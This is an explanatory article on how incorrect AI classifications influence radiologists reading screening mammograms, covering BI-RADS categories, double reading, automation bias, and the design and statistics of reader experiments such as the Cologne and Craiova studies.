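# How incorrect AI classifications shift radiologists' reading of mammograms

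## How mammograms are read and what an AI system adds

Screening mammography uses X-rays to find breast cancer early in women who have no symptoms. Radiologists, and in some countries specially trained radiographers, read the images and decide which women need further tests. Many of them now use AI software that scores each examination or marks areas that look suspicious, and readers tend to shift their judgment towards its output. This is the intended effect when the output is right, but wrong output can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer or call back a healthy woman. The subject drew wide attention in 2023, after an experiment in Cologne in which wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

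### The examination and what can follow from it

The German programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and the English programme invites women from 50 until they turn 71 every three years. At each visit a radiographer takes two views of each breast, one from above (craniocaudal) and one at an angle from the side (mediolateral oblique). A single view flattens the breast into one picture, so overlapping normal tissue can look like a growth or hide one. A shadow that appears in only one of the two views is often overlapping tissue. The reader therefore judges all four images together, alongside the woman's earlier ones if possible.

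To record the verdict, many radiologists use BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a scale that the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. The BI-RADS category is a score from 1 to 5, and it determines what happens next. The current version appears in the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025):

| BI-RADS category | Meaning | What happens next | Likelihood of cancer |
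|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up after six months, or continued surveillance | Above 0%, at most 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious | Tissue diagnosis (biopsy) | Above 2%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Tissue diagnosis (biopsy) | 95% or more |

Category 4 covers a wide range, so the ACR splits it by likelihood of cancer into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C (the rest). There is also a category 6, for a cancer already proved by biopsy, and a category 0, for an incomplete assessment. In screening, American readers use category 0 when something on the four images looks doubtful, and they call the woman back for more imaging before giving a final category. Reader experiments often simplify this by asking for a category from 1 to 5 and counting 3 or higher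 as a recall. On that scale, if an AI system leads a radiologist to change a 2 to a 3, the woman is recalled when she otherwise would not have been, whereas changing a 4 to a 5 makes little difference because both categories lead to a biopsy.

Recall means calling a screened woman back for further tests, and most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. In England, the tests are more imaging (usually mammography and ultrasound), a clinical examination and, if warranted, a needle biopsy, according to the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*. PRAIM, a German study of AI in routine screening, followed 461,818 women through 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Out of every 1,000 women, the sites recalled about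 42 and recommended a biopsy for about 10, and about 6 had cancer.

The figure of six per 1,000 holds for Germany as a whole. Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie's *Jahresbericht Evaluation 2023* (2025), the annual report on the national programme, gives 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, with 8.7 at a woman's first screen and 5.8 at later ones. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives a higher English rate of 9.0 per 1,000 for 2024/25, probably in part because the longer gap between screens there gives cancers more time to appear. At these rates, a reader goes through roughly 110 to 160 examinations for each cancer that screening finds. An English reader who does the required minimum of 4,000 screening cases a year will see perhaps 36 cancers.

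Some women are diagnosed with breast cancer after a negative screening result but before their next appointment is due. Radiologists call these interval cancers. Some of them grew after the screen, and some were already visible on it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study from 2026, the national programme detected only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, although two radiologists read every mammogram.

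### One reader or two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram. Programmes elsewhere mostly use double reading, in which two readers assess each examination and a rule settles their disagreements (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* reports that double reading finds about 10% more cancers, which means that in a typical centre one reader will have missed roughly a tenth of the cancers that the other found.

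Screening programmes differ in whether the two readers assess a mammogram independently. German radiologists read separately. In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme requires double reading but lets each service decide whether the second reader works "blind", without knowing the first reader's verdict. According to its guidance, paperwork sometimes reveals the verdict anyway. Blind reading seems to catch more cancers but also produce more false alarms. A second reader who can see a colleague's opinion is in much the same position as one who can see an AI score, so the influence of a visible opinion on readers predates AI.

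When the two readers disagree, the ECIBC, the European Commission's initiative on breast cancer, distinguishes between arbitration, where a third reader reviews the case, and consensus, where the two readers discuss it until they agree. The distinction is less clear in practice. An English service may send the case to a third reader or to a small panel. In Germany, a consensus conference of at least both readers and a head radiologist reviews every examination that either reader found suspicious. In PRAIM, nearly 12% of examinations went to such a conference, which decided not to recall about two thirds of those women.

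In all these arrangements, the conference or arbitrator sees only the cases that a reader has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot recover a cancer that both readers dismissed. Two radiologists who both become less vigilant because the same AI output shows nothing therefore protect the woman less than two who err independently.

### What the software puts in front of the reader

Computer aids for mammography have existed for about 30 years. In the older systems, engineers specified by hand which shapes, sizes and textures the computer should look for, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of five radiology societies. Current systems use deep learning, in which developers train a network on large collections of images and the network learns the relevant features from them.

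The AI system produces a number, which products display in several forms. Some give a score for the whole examination. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, and the trial treated 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). The same software also marks suspicious regions of the image with prompts, and many systems print a separate score beside each prompt. A heatmap shades the areas that contributed most to the result, but the reader has to work out what looked wrong there. Software can also propose a category on the radiologist's own scale, which goes further than a mark because it is an answer to the question the radiologist has to decide. For example, *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations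 of the European Society of Breast Imaging (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), shows a breast ultrasound lesion that a commercial program rated BI-RADS 4A.

The AI marks a region or calls an examination positive when its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software flag more of the cancers but also more healthy tissue. The system in PRAIM uses two thresholds. It tags examinations that score below the lower one as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For those that score above the upper one, it shows an alert only if the radiologist has read the examination as unsuspicious. With the settings in that study, 57% of examinations fell below the lower threshold, 1.5% fell above the upper one, and the remaining 42% or so carried no label.

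The software marks a region only if its score, which is continuous, passes a threshold. Two nearly identical shadows can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, so that one is marked and the other is not. A missing mark means only that the score stayed below the threshold. The software may have given that region the highest score in the examination, but if the product hides scores below the threshold, the radiologist sees an image with no marks.

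*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 systematic review, describes three ways that screening programmes use these systems. As support, the AI annotates the image and the radiologist decides. In triage, its score determines how many people read the examination. As an independent reader, it replaces one of the two radiologists. MASAI combined triage with support. Examinations the AI scored as high-risk went to two radiologists and all others went to one, and the radiologists saw the AI's prompts after a first look without them. EDITH, a British trial with a planned 660,000 women, compares two of the uses with ordinary double reading. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes one arm in which AI replaces the second reader and another in which it triages the examinations and the radiologists know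 the result.

AI can influence radiologists even when it isn't used as decision support. If it sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists who can recognise the low-risk pile know how it classified those cases. An independent AI reader doesn't affect the first radiologist if its result stays hidden, but when the two disagree, a human has to settle the case and may well know which opinion came from the AI. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a 2025 study of about 307,000 mammograms, tested two workflows with an independent AI reader. In one, the AI reading served as the second opinion whenever it matched the first radiologist's. In the other, it did so only when both were against recall. All other cases went to a second human reader.

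When a human reads the mammogram, that person formally makes the final decision, however the AI is used. Schiaffino and colleagues recommend that radiologists treat AI findings as an aid, which they may accept or overrule without having to explain why in the report. In practice, they may not overrule the AI as freely as this allows.

### Right and wrong answers

Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately a person or an AI system reads mammograms. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the reader calls negative. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was 73.8% with standard double reading and 80.5% with AI, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026).

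An invented example shows how they work for an AI system. Suppose that 1,000 women attend, that 8 of them have cancer, and that the software flags 6 of those 8 along with 50 of the 992 women who are healthy. Its sensitivity is 6/8, or 75%, and its specificity is 942/992, or about 95%. Each woman falls under one of four outcomes, and what happens to her then depends on the radiologist:

| AI outcome | Women | If the radiologist follows the AI | If the radiologist overrules it |
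|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (cancer, flagged) | 6 | Cancer found | Cancer missed |
| False negative (cancer, not flagged) | 2 | Cancer missed | Cancer found |
| False positive (no cancer, flagged) | 50 | Needless recall | No recall |
| True negative (no cancer, not flagged) | 942 | No recall | Needless recall |

Only 2 of the 944 women without a flag have cancer, so trusting a clean result is correct 99.8% of the time, and a radiologist could do it for weeks before missing a cancer. Of the 56 women with a flag, 50 are healthy. A radiologist who used this system every day would therefore learn to read unflagged mammograms less carefully and to dismiss flags, and both habits lead to missed cancers.

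### Automation bias, under-reliance and anchoring

Following the AI can help more radiologists reach the right answer, as it did in two cases that Schiaffino and colleagues reproduce from an experiment with 14 radiologists. The first woman had an invasive cancer. Four of the radiologists would have recalled her on their own, and 11 would have when they could see the AI's outlines and scores. The second woman had no cancer, and the number who would have recalled her fell from 12 to 7 with the AI.

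Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of using one's own judgment, so that the system's errors become the user's. Brady and colleagues say that tiredness and short staffing may make it worse. In an error of omission, the radiologist misses an abnormality that the software also missed. Conti and colleagues give a typical example: during a busy session the software marks nothing, the radiologist signs off the examination as negative without looking closely, and a small spiky mass goes unnoticed. In an error of commission, the radiologist accepts a false mark around normal tissue and recalls a healthy woman. Errors of omission are rarer in screening but much more serious.

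Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which the user rejects or ignores a correct suggestion. For example, a radiologist who has dismissed dozens of false prompts may also dismiss a true one and miss a cancer that the software detected. Trying to reduce automation bias by making radiologists more suspicious of AI can increase under-reliance.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one has formed or been shown. Conti and colleagues imagine a radiologist who has doubts about the faintly spiky edge of a lesion, sees that the AI gives it a low score, and reports it as probably benign. A biopsy later shows that it is cancer. In this example, anchoring and automation bias are the same error. They differ when the radiologist reads the mammogram before seeing the AI result, because the anchor is then the radiologist's own opinion, and anchoring causes under-reliance on the AI.

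## Testing whether a wrong AI answer moves a reader

A radiologist who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have followed it or made the mistake independently. To tell the two apart, researchers have radiologists read the same images with and without the AI's output. They usually do this in a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several clinicians interpret the same set of images. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes such tests as common for software that assists clinicians. Most of them measure whether the software helps on average. A test for automation bias also needs enough wrong AI answers and a way to know what the readers would have done without them.

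### Where the wrong answers come from

Experimenters can use a real product's errors or plant their own. For *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) planted errors. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. An investigator, rather than an actual AI system, chose the answer for each image, calling 4 of the 45 cancers "normal" and 8 of the 45 healthy chests "abnormal".

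Planting wrong AI answers spares researchers from having to collect real ones, which are rare. If an AI system misses 2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, a study that needs 40 such misses has to go through 20,000 examinations to find them. Planting also lets researchers choose which images get a wrong answer. Ideally they choose at random, or show each image with a right answer to half the readers and with a wrong answer to the other half. Bernstein and colleagues did neither, and their selection was uneven. Without AI, the radiologists erred in 2.7% of readings of the four cancers that were given wrong answers, but in 51.4% of readings of the eight healthy chests that were. The false negatives were therefore on easy cancers, and the false positives were on healthy images that already looked suspicious.

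A commercial system, such as the one Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested at the Karolinska in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, makes realistic errors, but cases that are hard for software tend to be hard for people too. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) found this in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, which re-analysed an experiment with an older computer aid. In that experiment, 50 readers assessed 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer. Povyakalo and colleagues called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it unaided. The computer marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones (27%).

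This makes it misleading to compare readers' accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. In those data, 44 of the 50 readers found on average 90% of the easy cancers and 29% of the difficult ones without computer aid. A paper has this flaw if it attributes such a gap to the AI without giving unaided results for the same two groups of cases.

The share of wrong answers also matters. The AI was wrong in 12 of 90 cases in the study by Bernstein and colleagues, and in 12 of 40 in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the Cologne experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Readers who meet an error in nearly a third of cases may become warier than they would be in a clinic, and the experiment would then understate the effect. Errors also differ in size. If the AI suggests BI-RADS category 5 for a plainly normal mammogram,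 most radiologists will notice the error. A 3 in place of a 2 is easier to believe, and it is enough to cause a recall.

Readers who know that some of the AI's answers are deliberately wrong will look for the errors, which probably shrinks the effect, while readers who expect an excellent system may rely on it more. Bernstein and colleagues told their readers that they were evaluating several AI programs, each with an area under the curve above 0.85. (This is the probability that a system ranks a random case with disease above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The planted answers did reach that figure, but the programs did not exist. The researchers excluded one radiologist who suspected that they were interested in the radiologists' own behaviour. A paper should give the wording of the instructions and the number of readers who realised they were misleading.

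### Subtracting the errors that readers make anyway

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* shows why an experiment needs unaided readings of the same images. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, the very experienced readers reported some degree of suspicion in 11 of 30 readings both with and without the AI, so the aided readings alone would have made its influence on them look strong. Among the inexperienced readers, the number rose from 11 without the AI to 23 with it.

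Some definitions of automation bias don't separate errors caused by the AI from errors readers would have made without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, even if the resident would have chosen the same answer unaided. A paper may have this problem if it reports that "readers followed 40% of the wrong suggestions" without giving an unaided error rate for comparison.

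Even with a baseline, some changes of mind are due to chance, because radiologists don't always give the same answer when they see an image again. Suppose, in an invented experiment, that radiologists read a set of images unaided and get 100 readings right and 40 wrong. They later read the same images twice more, in random order, once unaided and once beside a wrong AI answer:

| First unaided reading | Readings | Wrong on second unaided reading | Wrong beside the wrong AI answer |
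|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 140 | 40 | 66 |

Of the 100 readings that were correct at first, 30 become wrong when radiologists reread the cases with the AI's answer. But 10 become wrong when they reread the cases without it, because some of the first answers were lucky and some of the cases were borderline. The AI therefore accounts for 30 − 10 = 20 of the changes, or 20% of the initially correct readings. Without the second unaided reading, the researchers would report 30% and overstate the effect by half.

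The AI also does harm in the second row. Readers correct 10 of their 40 errors when they look again unaided, but only 4 when the AI repeats the error, so the AI prevents 6 corrections. In total it adds 26 errors in 140 readings, which lowers accuracy by about 19 percentage points. Subtracting the 40 errors in the first unaided reading from the 66 in the aided one gives the same total. This makes the repeat reading unnecessary for finding the total, provided that chance changes cancel out, as they do here with 10 in each direction. Povyakalo and colleagues state the same relationship as an identity, in which the change in the share of correct decisions equals the share that the computer helped minus the share that it hindered. If a paper gives only the share of correct readings that turned wrong, it is worth looking for the overall accuracy on those cases.

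Researchers can measure how often radiologists change their minds without any AI. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, asked five expert screen readers to interpret the same mammograms in two identical sessions. Median sensitivity was 70% and median specificity was 82% in both sessions. Yet agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so individual answers changed even though the medians did not.

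### Gaps between sessions and the order of reading

*Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023) examined 29 experiments that compared clinicians with and without machine-learning support. In 83% of them, the same clinicians worked in both conditions. The alternative is to give the AI to only one of two groups. No radiologist then reads the same images twice, so memory of them can't affect the results, but the effect of the AI is harder to separate from differences between radiologists.

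Readers differ widely in which women they recall. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that two English readers agreed about recall for 93.6% of 86,287 women at their first screen, but in nearly all of those cases neither reader wanted to recall the woman. At least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 of the women, and the two disagreed about 52% of those. A study that compares separate groups of radiologists therefore needs many of them, assigned at random. With only five readers in each group, the results could differ by 10 points for reasons unrelated to AI.

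When the same radiologists read the same images twice, the researchers have to leave enough time between readings for them to forget the images. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite an experiment in which a gap of 50 days removed all conscious memory of the images. In the 68 radiology experiments they examined, the median gap was 14 days. Nuutinen and Leskelä found gaps from a few hours to two months. They warn against waiting too long, because clinicians gain experience and may change their criteria in the meantime.

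A long gap between sessions doesn't remove the effect of order. If the AI session always comes last, the effects of anything else that changed, such as practice or boredom, are counted as effects of the AI. The usual remedy is a balanced crossover, as in the prostate MRI study *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*. Each of 16 readers read 15 cases with AI and 15 without, then read the same cases four weeks later with the conditions swapped. Of the 68 experiments that Haygood and colleagues examined, 22 balanced the order of the conditions, 15 put at least one condition in the same position for every reader, and 12 were described in too little detail to tell.

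The order of reading sessions can affect results as much as the AI does. In a crossover study by Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI, 28 days apart. The odds of a correct answer, judged against a panel of radiologists, were 24% lower in the second session than in the first, after adjusting for which session had the AI. If the AI had always come second, this drop would have looked like an effect of the AI.

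Al-Bazzaz and colleagues always held the AI session second. Bernstein and colleagues always began without AI and ended with a version that drew a box around the suspicious area. Practice should have reduced errors over the sessions, so it probably doesn't explain why errors rose once the AI appeared, but it could explain part of the box's advantage. A paper with the flaw of a fixed order either states that readers worked first without AI and then with it, or doesn't mention the order.

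In some experiments, the reader gives an answer, sees the AI's, and immediately answers again. Baltay and colleagues recorded both answers in their AI session and found that, by the original labels, 184 wrong answers became right and 59 right answers became wrong. This design avoids the problem of readers remembering cases from an earlier session, and it leaves little time for answers to change by chance. But the reader has already committed to an answer, so the result may not hold for software that shows its marks from the start. A reader who knows that help is coming may also take less care over the first answer. Baltay and colleagues checked for this and found that the first answers were right 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI.

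### Deciding which answer was wrong

All of these calculations assume that the researchers know when the AI is wrong. The best evidence is a biopsy showing cancer, or follow-up showing that a woman remained free of it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if the regional register recorded a diagnosis within two years of the mammogram. This measure is objective, but some of those cancers may not have been visible yet. If a cancer was not visible, a radiologist who agreed with the AI that the image showed nothing was not misled. An experiment on missed cancers should therefore also confirm that each cancer was visible on the mammogram.

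Pathology is less useful for checking the BI-RADS category. It can show that a lump was harmless, but not whether a radiologist should have rated it 2 or 3 from the image. Researchers rely on expert consensus to decide that, although experts disagree.

Baltay and colleagues show how much the result depends on the choice of reference labels. They first scored the students against labels from a public image collection that had also been used to train the AI, and found that students went along with a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of trials. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then regraded the images and judged 23 of the 50 to be indeterminate. Leaving those out reduced the figure to 11.4%, and applying the panel's labels to the other 27 reduced it to 7.8%. The apparent over-reliance had halved, although neither the students' answers nor the AI's had changed. The panel may not have been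 right either, since its members' initial grades agreed only slightly better than chance. A paper deserves suspicion if its reference labels come from the collection that trained the AI, or if it doesn't explain how it handled borderline cases.

### What to measure

The basic measure is readers' accuracy with and without AI, calculated separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, because an overall average can hide both effects. Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment that had originally found no significant effect of a computer aid on sensitivity or specificity. With the aid, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, while the 6 strongest found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. This result calls for some caution because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, and six people selected for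 an excellent first performance will tend to do a little worse the next time. They argue that this tendency explains little of the result, because a reader's overall ranking was only weakly linked to sensitivity.

The second measure is the share of correct first readings that turn wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a rate of 7% from an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Such a rate depends on which decisions are counted in the denominator. Suppose readers make 100 decisions, the AI is wrong in 20 of them, and the readers were right at first in 14 of those 20. If 7 of the 14 then turn wrong, the rate is 7% of all decisions but 50% of those in which a wrong AI answer could have changed a correct reading to a wrong one.

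Researchers can also measure how far an answer moves. One way is to treat the final answer as a weighted average of the reader's own answer and the AI's:

weight of the AI = (final answer − own answer) / (AI's answer − own answer)

If a radiologist would have given a mammogram a BI-RADS category of 2, but sees the AI suggest a 4 and settles on a 3, they have given the AI a weight of one half. Aubreville fitted a model of this kind and found a moderate pull towards the AI, which was stronger under time pressure. This measure can detect anchoring even when the reader doesn't fully adopt the AI's answer. It works better for percentages than for BI-RADS categories, because the steps between categories differ in their consequences. To deal with this, the simulation with breast imaging residents grouped the categories into 1–2, 3 and 4–5 and counted an answer as accurate if it fell in the correct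 group.

Confidence ratings can reveal an influence that doesn't change the decision, for example when a radiologist still recalls the woman but is less sure. But Bernstein and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 and found hardly any effect on it, even though the wrong AI answers led to many more mistakes.

Shorter reading times may mean that radiologists search less carefully when the AI shows nothing, but they may equally mean that the radiologists have got used to the task. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) re-analysed six radiology experiments in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* and found that time per case fell by 9% to 23% within a session. Eye tracking is more direct because it can distinguish a cancer that the radiologist never looked at from one they looked at and dismissed. The Nottingham researchers used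 it this way, recording how often and for how long readers looked, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

### Why 100 readings are not 100 separate pieces of evidence

If ten radiologists each read the same ten mammograms, they produce 100 readings, but these are not independent. A cautious radiologist recalls more women across the whole set, and a subtle cancer is hard for everyone to spot. An analysis that ignores this usually makes the result look more certain than it is.

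The problem is larger when the readings within a group are more similar. If each case has *m* readings and the correlation between readings of the same case is *r*, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. Suppose 30 of the 100 readings turn wrong. If the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 39%. With ten readings per case and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 100 readings give only as much precision as about 36 independent ones, and the interval runs from 15% to 45%. Similarity among readings by the same radiologist widens the interval further.

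A mixed model deals with this by giving every reader and every case a term of its own:

log-odds of a correct reading = baseline + effect of the AI + reader + case

The reader term captures how skilled or cautious each reader is, and the case term captures how difficult each image is. Clustered errors are a simpler approach, in which the analyst fits an ordinary regression but calculates the uncertainty from the variation between readers. Baltay and colleagues used a method of this kind, which accounted for each student giving many answers but not for all the students seeing the same 50 images.

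A statistical model cannot make up for too few readers or too few AI errors. Bernstein and colleagues used a mixed model, but five radiologists and four planted false negatives give only 20 readings per condition. The radiologists' error rate without AI was 2.7%, with a confidence interval from 0.4% to 16%.

A study that reports many readings but analyzes them with a plain chi-squared test or t-test may be treating related readings as independent. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used chi-squared tests, although three radiologists produced all the readings. Reviews can have the same problem. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule detection on CT, included only studies in which the same readers interpreted the same cases in both conditions. None of these studies reported the paired data that a proper analysis needs, so the pooled confidence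 intervals are probably too narrow.

### Sets with far more cancers than a clinic sees

Nearly all reader experiments use test sets enriched with cancers, because with six cancers per 1,000 women the readers would spend weeks on normal images. Radiologists who keep finding cancers come to expect them, which can affect sensitivity and specificity even though neither depends in principle on how many of the women have cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe how people who expect few abnormalities need stronger evidence before they report one and give up searching sooner. An enriched set makes readers more likely to accept weaker evidence and to search for longer.

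At the Karolinska, where half of the women in the test set had cancer, the radiologists recalled 33% of the healthy women when they read without AI. The original screening radiologists had recalled 2% of the same women. When readers recall so many women, an AI system with a threshold suited to ordinary screening can lead them to drop many recalls, including correct ones. The shift might be much smaller among radiologists whose unaided reading was normal. A paper with this problem will report an unaided specificity far below that of any screening programme.

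Besides enrichment, a test differs from clinical work in that mistakes don't harm patients. Two studies that gave radiologists mammograms they had previously read at work came to different conclusions. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues, whose test sets contained about 10% cancers, found that their ten readers did slightly better in the test. Agreement between test and clinic was 0.69 to 0.73, not far below the 0.77 for two identical tests. An experiment can therefore show that wrong AI answers move radiologists, but the size of the effect may differ in the clinic.

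Readers' expectations also change during a session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues re-analysed reading experiments and found that, in the three with the longest sessions, readers became less inclined to call an image abnormal as they went on. Across 100 chest CT scans, sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points. The shorter mammography sessions, with 27 or 50 cases, showed no such change. If the AI's misses come late in a long session, some of this decline will look like automation bias, so researchers should shuffle the cases separately for each reader and keep sessions short.

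## Wrong category suggestions and the reader's experience

Sánchez regards the Cologne study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, aided by suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The experimenters had chosen the suggestions themselves. Images in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), show the program loading a mammogram, appearing to evaluate it and displaying a heatmap, which the reader could switch off. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

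Dratsch and colleagues divided the radiologists into three groups by experience. Hall (2023), in *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, gives their average time in mammography, and AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives their average time in radiology as a whole:

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
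|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Time in radiology | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Time in mammography | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Correct category when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct category when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Degree of bias towards suggestions that were too high | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

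The three groups did about equally well when the AI suggested the correct category. For the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers chose the correct category for two or three on average, and very experienced readers for five or six. A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. Overall scores calculated from the table are about 62% for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced, so the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by always copying the AI.

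The degree of bias measures how strongly readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high, which in practice would lead to needless recalls and biopsies. It is presumably a total over several mammograms. It can't be the average shift per mammogram, because a category can move by at most four steps, and some readers in the group that averaged 4.0 must have scored higher than that. The inexperienced readers scored significantly higher than the very experienced ones, and only just significantly higher than the moderately experienced ones (P = 0.044).

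The inexperienced readers also had little confidence in themselves. According to Hall, they rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at assigning categories at 2. The AI was wrong in 12 of 50 cases, so a 9 was too high. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may make readers more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is plausible, but confidence and experience rose together in their sample, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* also quotes their worry that radiologists who have come to trust an AI will "stop critically engaging with the AI results". Reading times did fall during the experiment, but practice with the program could explain that too.

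### What the Cologne figures leave open

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without AI, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to Hall. The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% is between two different sets of mammograms, so part of it may be due to harder images among the 12 with wrong suggestions. Sánchez credits the study with strong internal validity because the same readers saw both right and wrong suggestions, but that holds only if the two sets were about equally difficult.

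The missing baseline also makes it harder to judge the effect of experience. The very experienced readers may have been better at resisting wrong suggestions, or just better at reading those 12 mammograms. But the difficulty of the mammograms probably doesn't explain all the errors, because Health Imaging reports that readers were more likely to choose a wrong category when the AI had suggested it.

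The accuracy figures also reflect a stricter standard than clinical practice, since any departure from the reference category counts as an error, even a 4 instead of a 5. An accuracy of 19.8% therefore doesn't mean that four in five women would have received the wrong care. Sánchez adds that the readings had no clinical consequences and that products in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 cases.

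Most of the participants were near beginners in mammography, as 22 of the 27 belonged to groups that averaged 13 months of experience or less. The result for very experienced radiologists rests on five people. If they are a fair sample of such readers, the 95% confidence interval around their 45.5% runs from about 34% to 57%, which is still far below 82.3%. The interval accounts for differences between readers but not for the choice of mammograms.

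### Residents using a real product

A much smaller figure comes from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), a study in Craiova, Romania, of ten residents (doctors training to be radiologists) with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging. The residents read 112 examinations and gave each breast its own category, producing 2,230 readings. Most of the examinations were of a kind that doctors order to investigate a symptom or another finding, or to check a woman outside a screening programme.

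The residents first read the images without AI. Four weeks later they read them again, this time with the output of BreastView, a commercial AI product, and their own earlier answers, which they could keep or change. BreastView marked suspicious regions and gave a suspicion level of none, low, medium or high. It analysed only the ordinary mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis images, which show the breast in thin slices.

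The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 readings (9.7%) and their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, in 429 (19.2%). The changes of category mostly went in the direction of the AI's output:

| AI output | Readings | Category raised | Category lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 12 | 67 |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 1 | 5 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 | 16 |
| High suspicion | 330 | 63 | 3 |

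Two experts had agreed on a reference category for each breast. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the resident closer to the experts and 80 took the resident further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose only slightly, from 46.6% to 47.6%. The improvement was clearer for breasts that the experts had placed in category 4 or 5. Residents put 72.0% of these in category 4 or 5 before they saw the AI's suggestions and 82.3% afterwards, and the number of other breasts they put in those categories did not increase overall. These results don't show whether the residents found more cancers, because the researchers did not compare the residents' answers with biopsies or follow-up.

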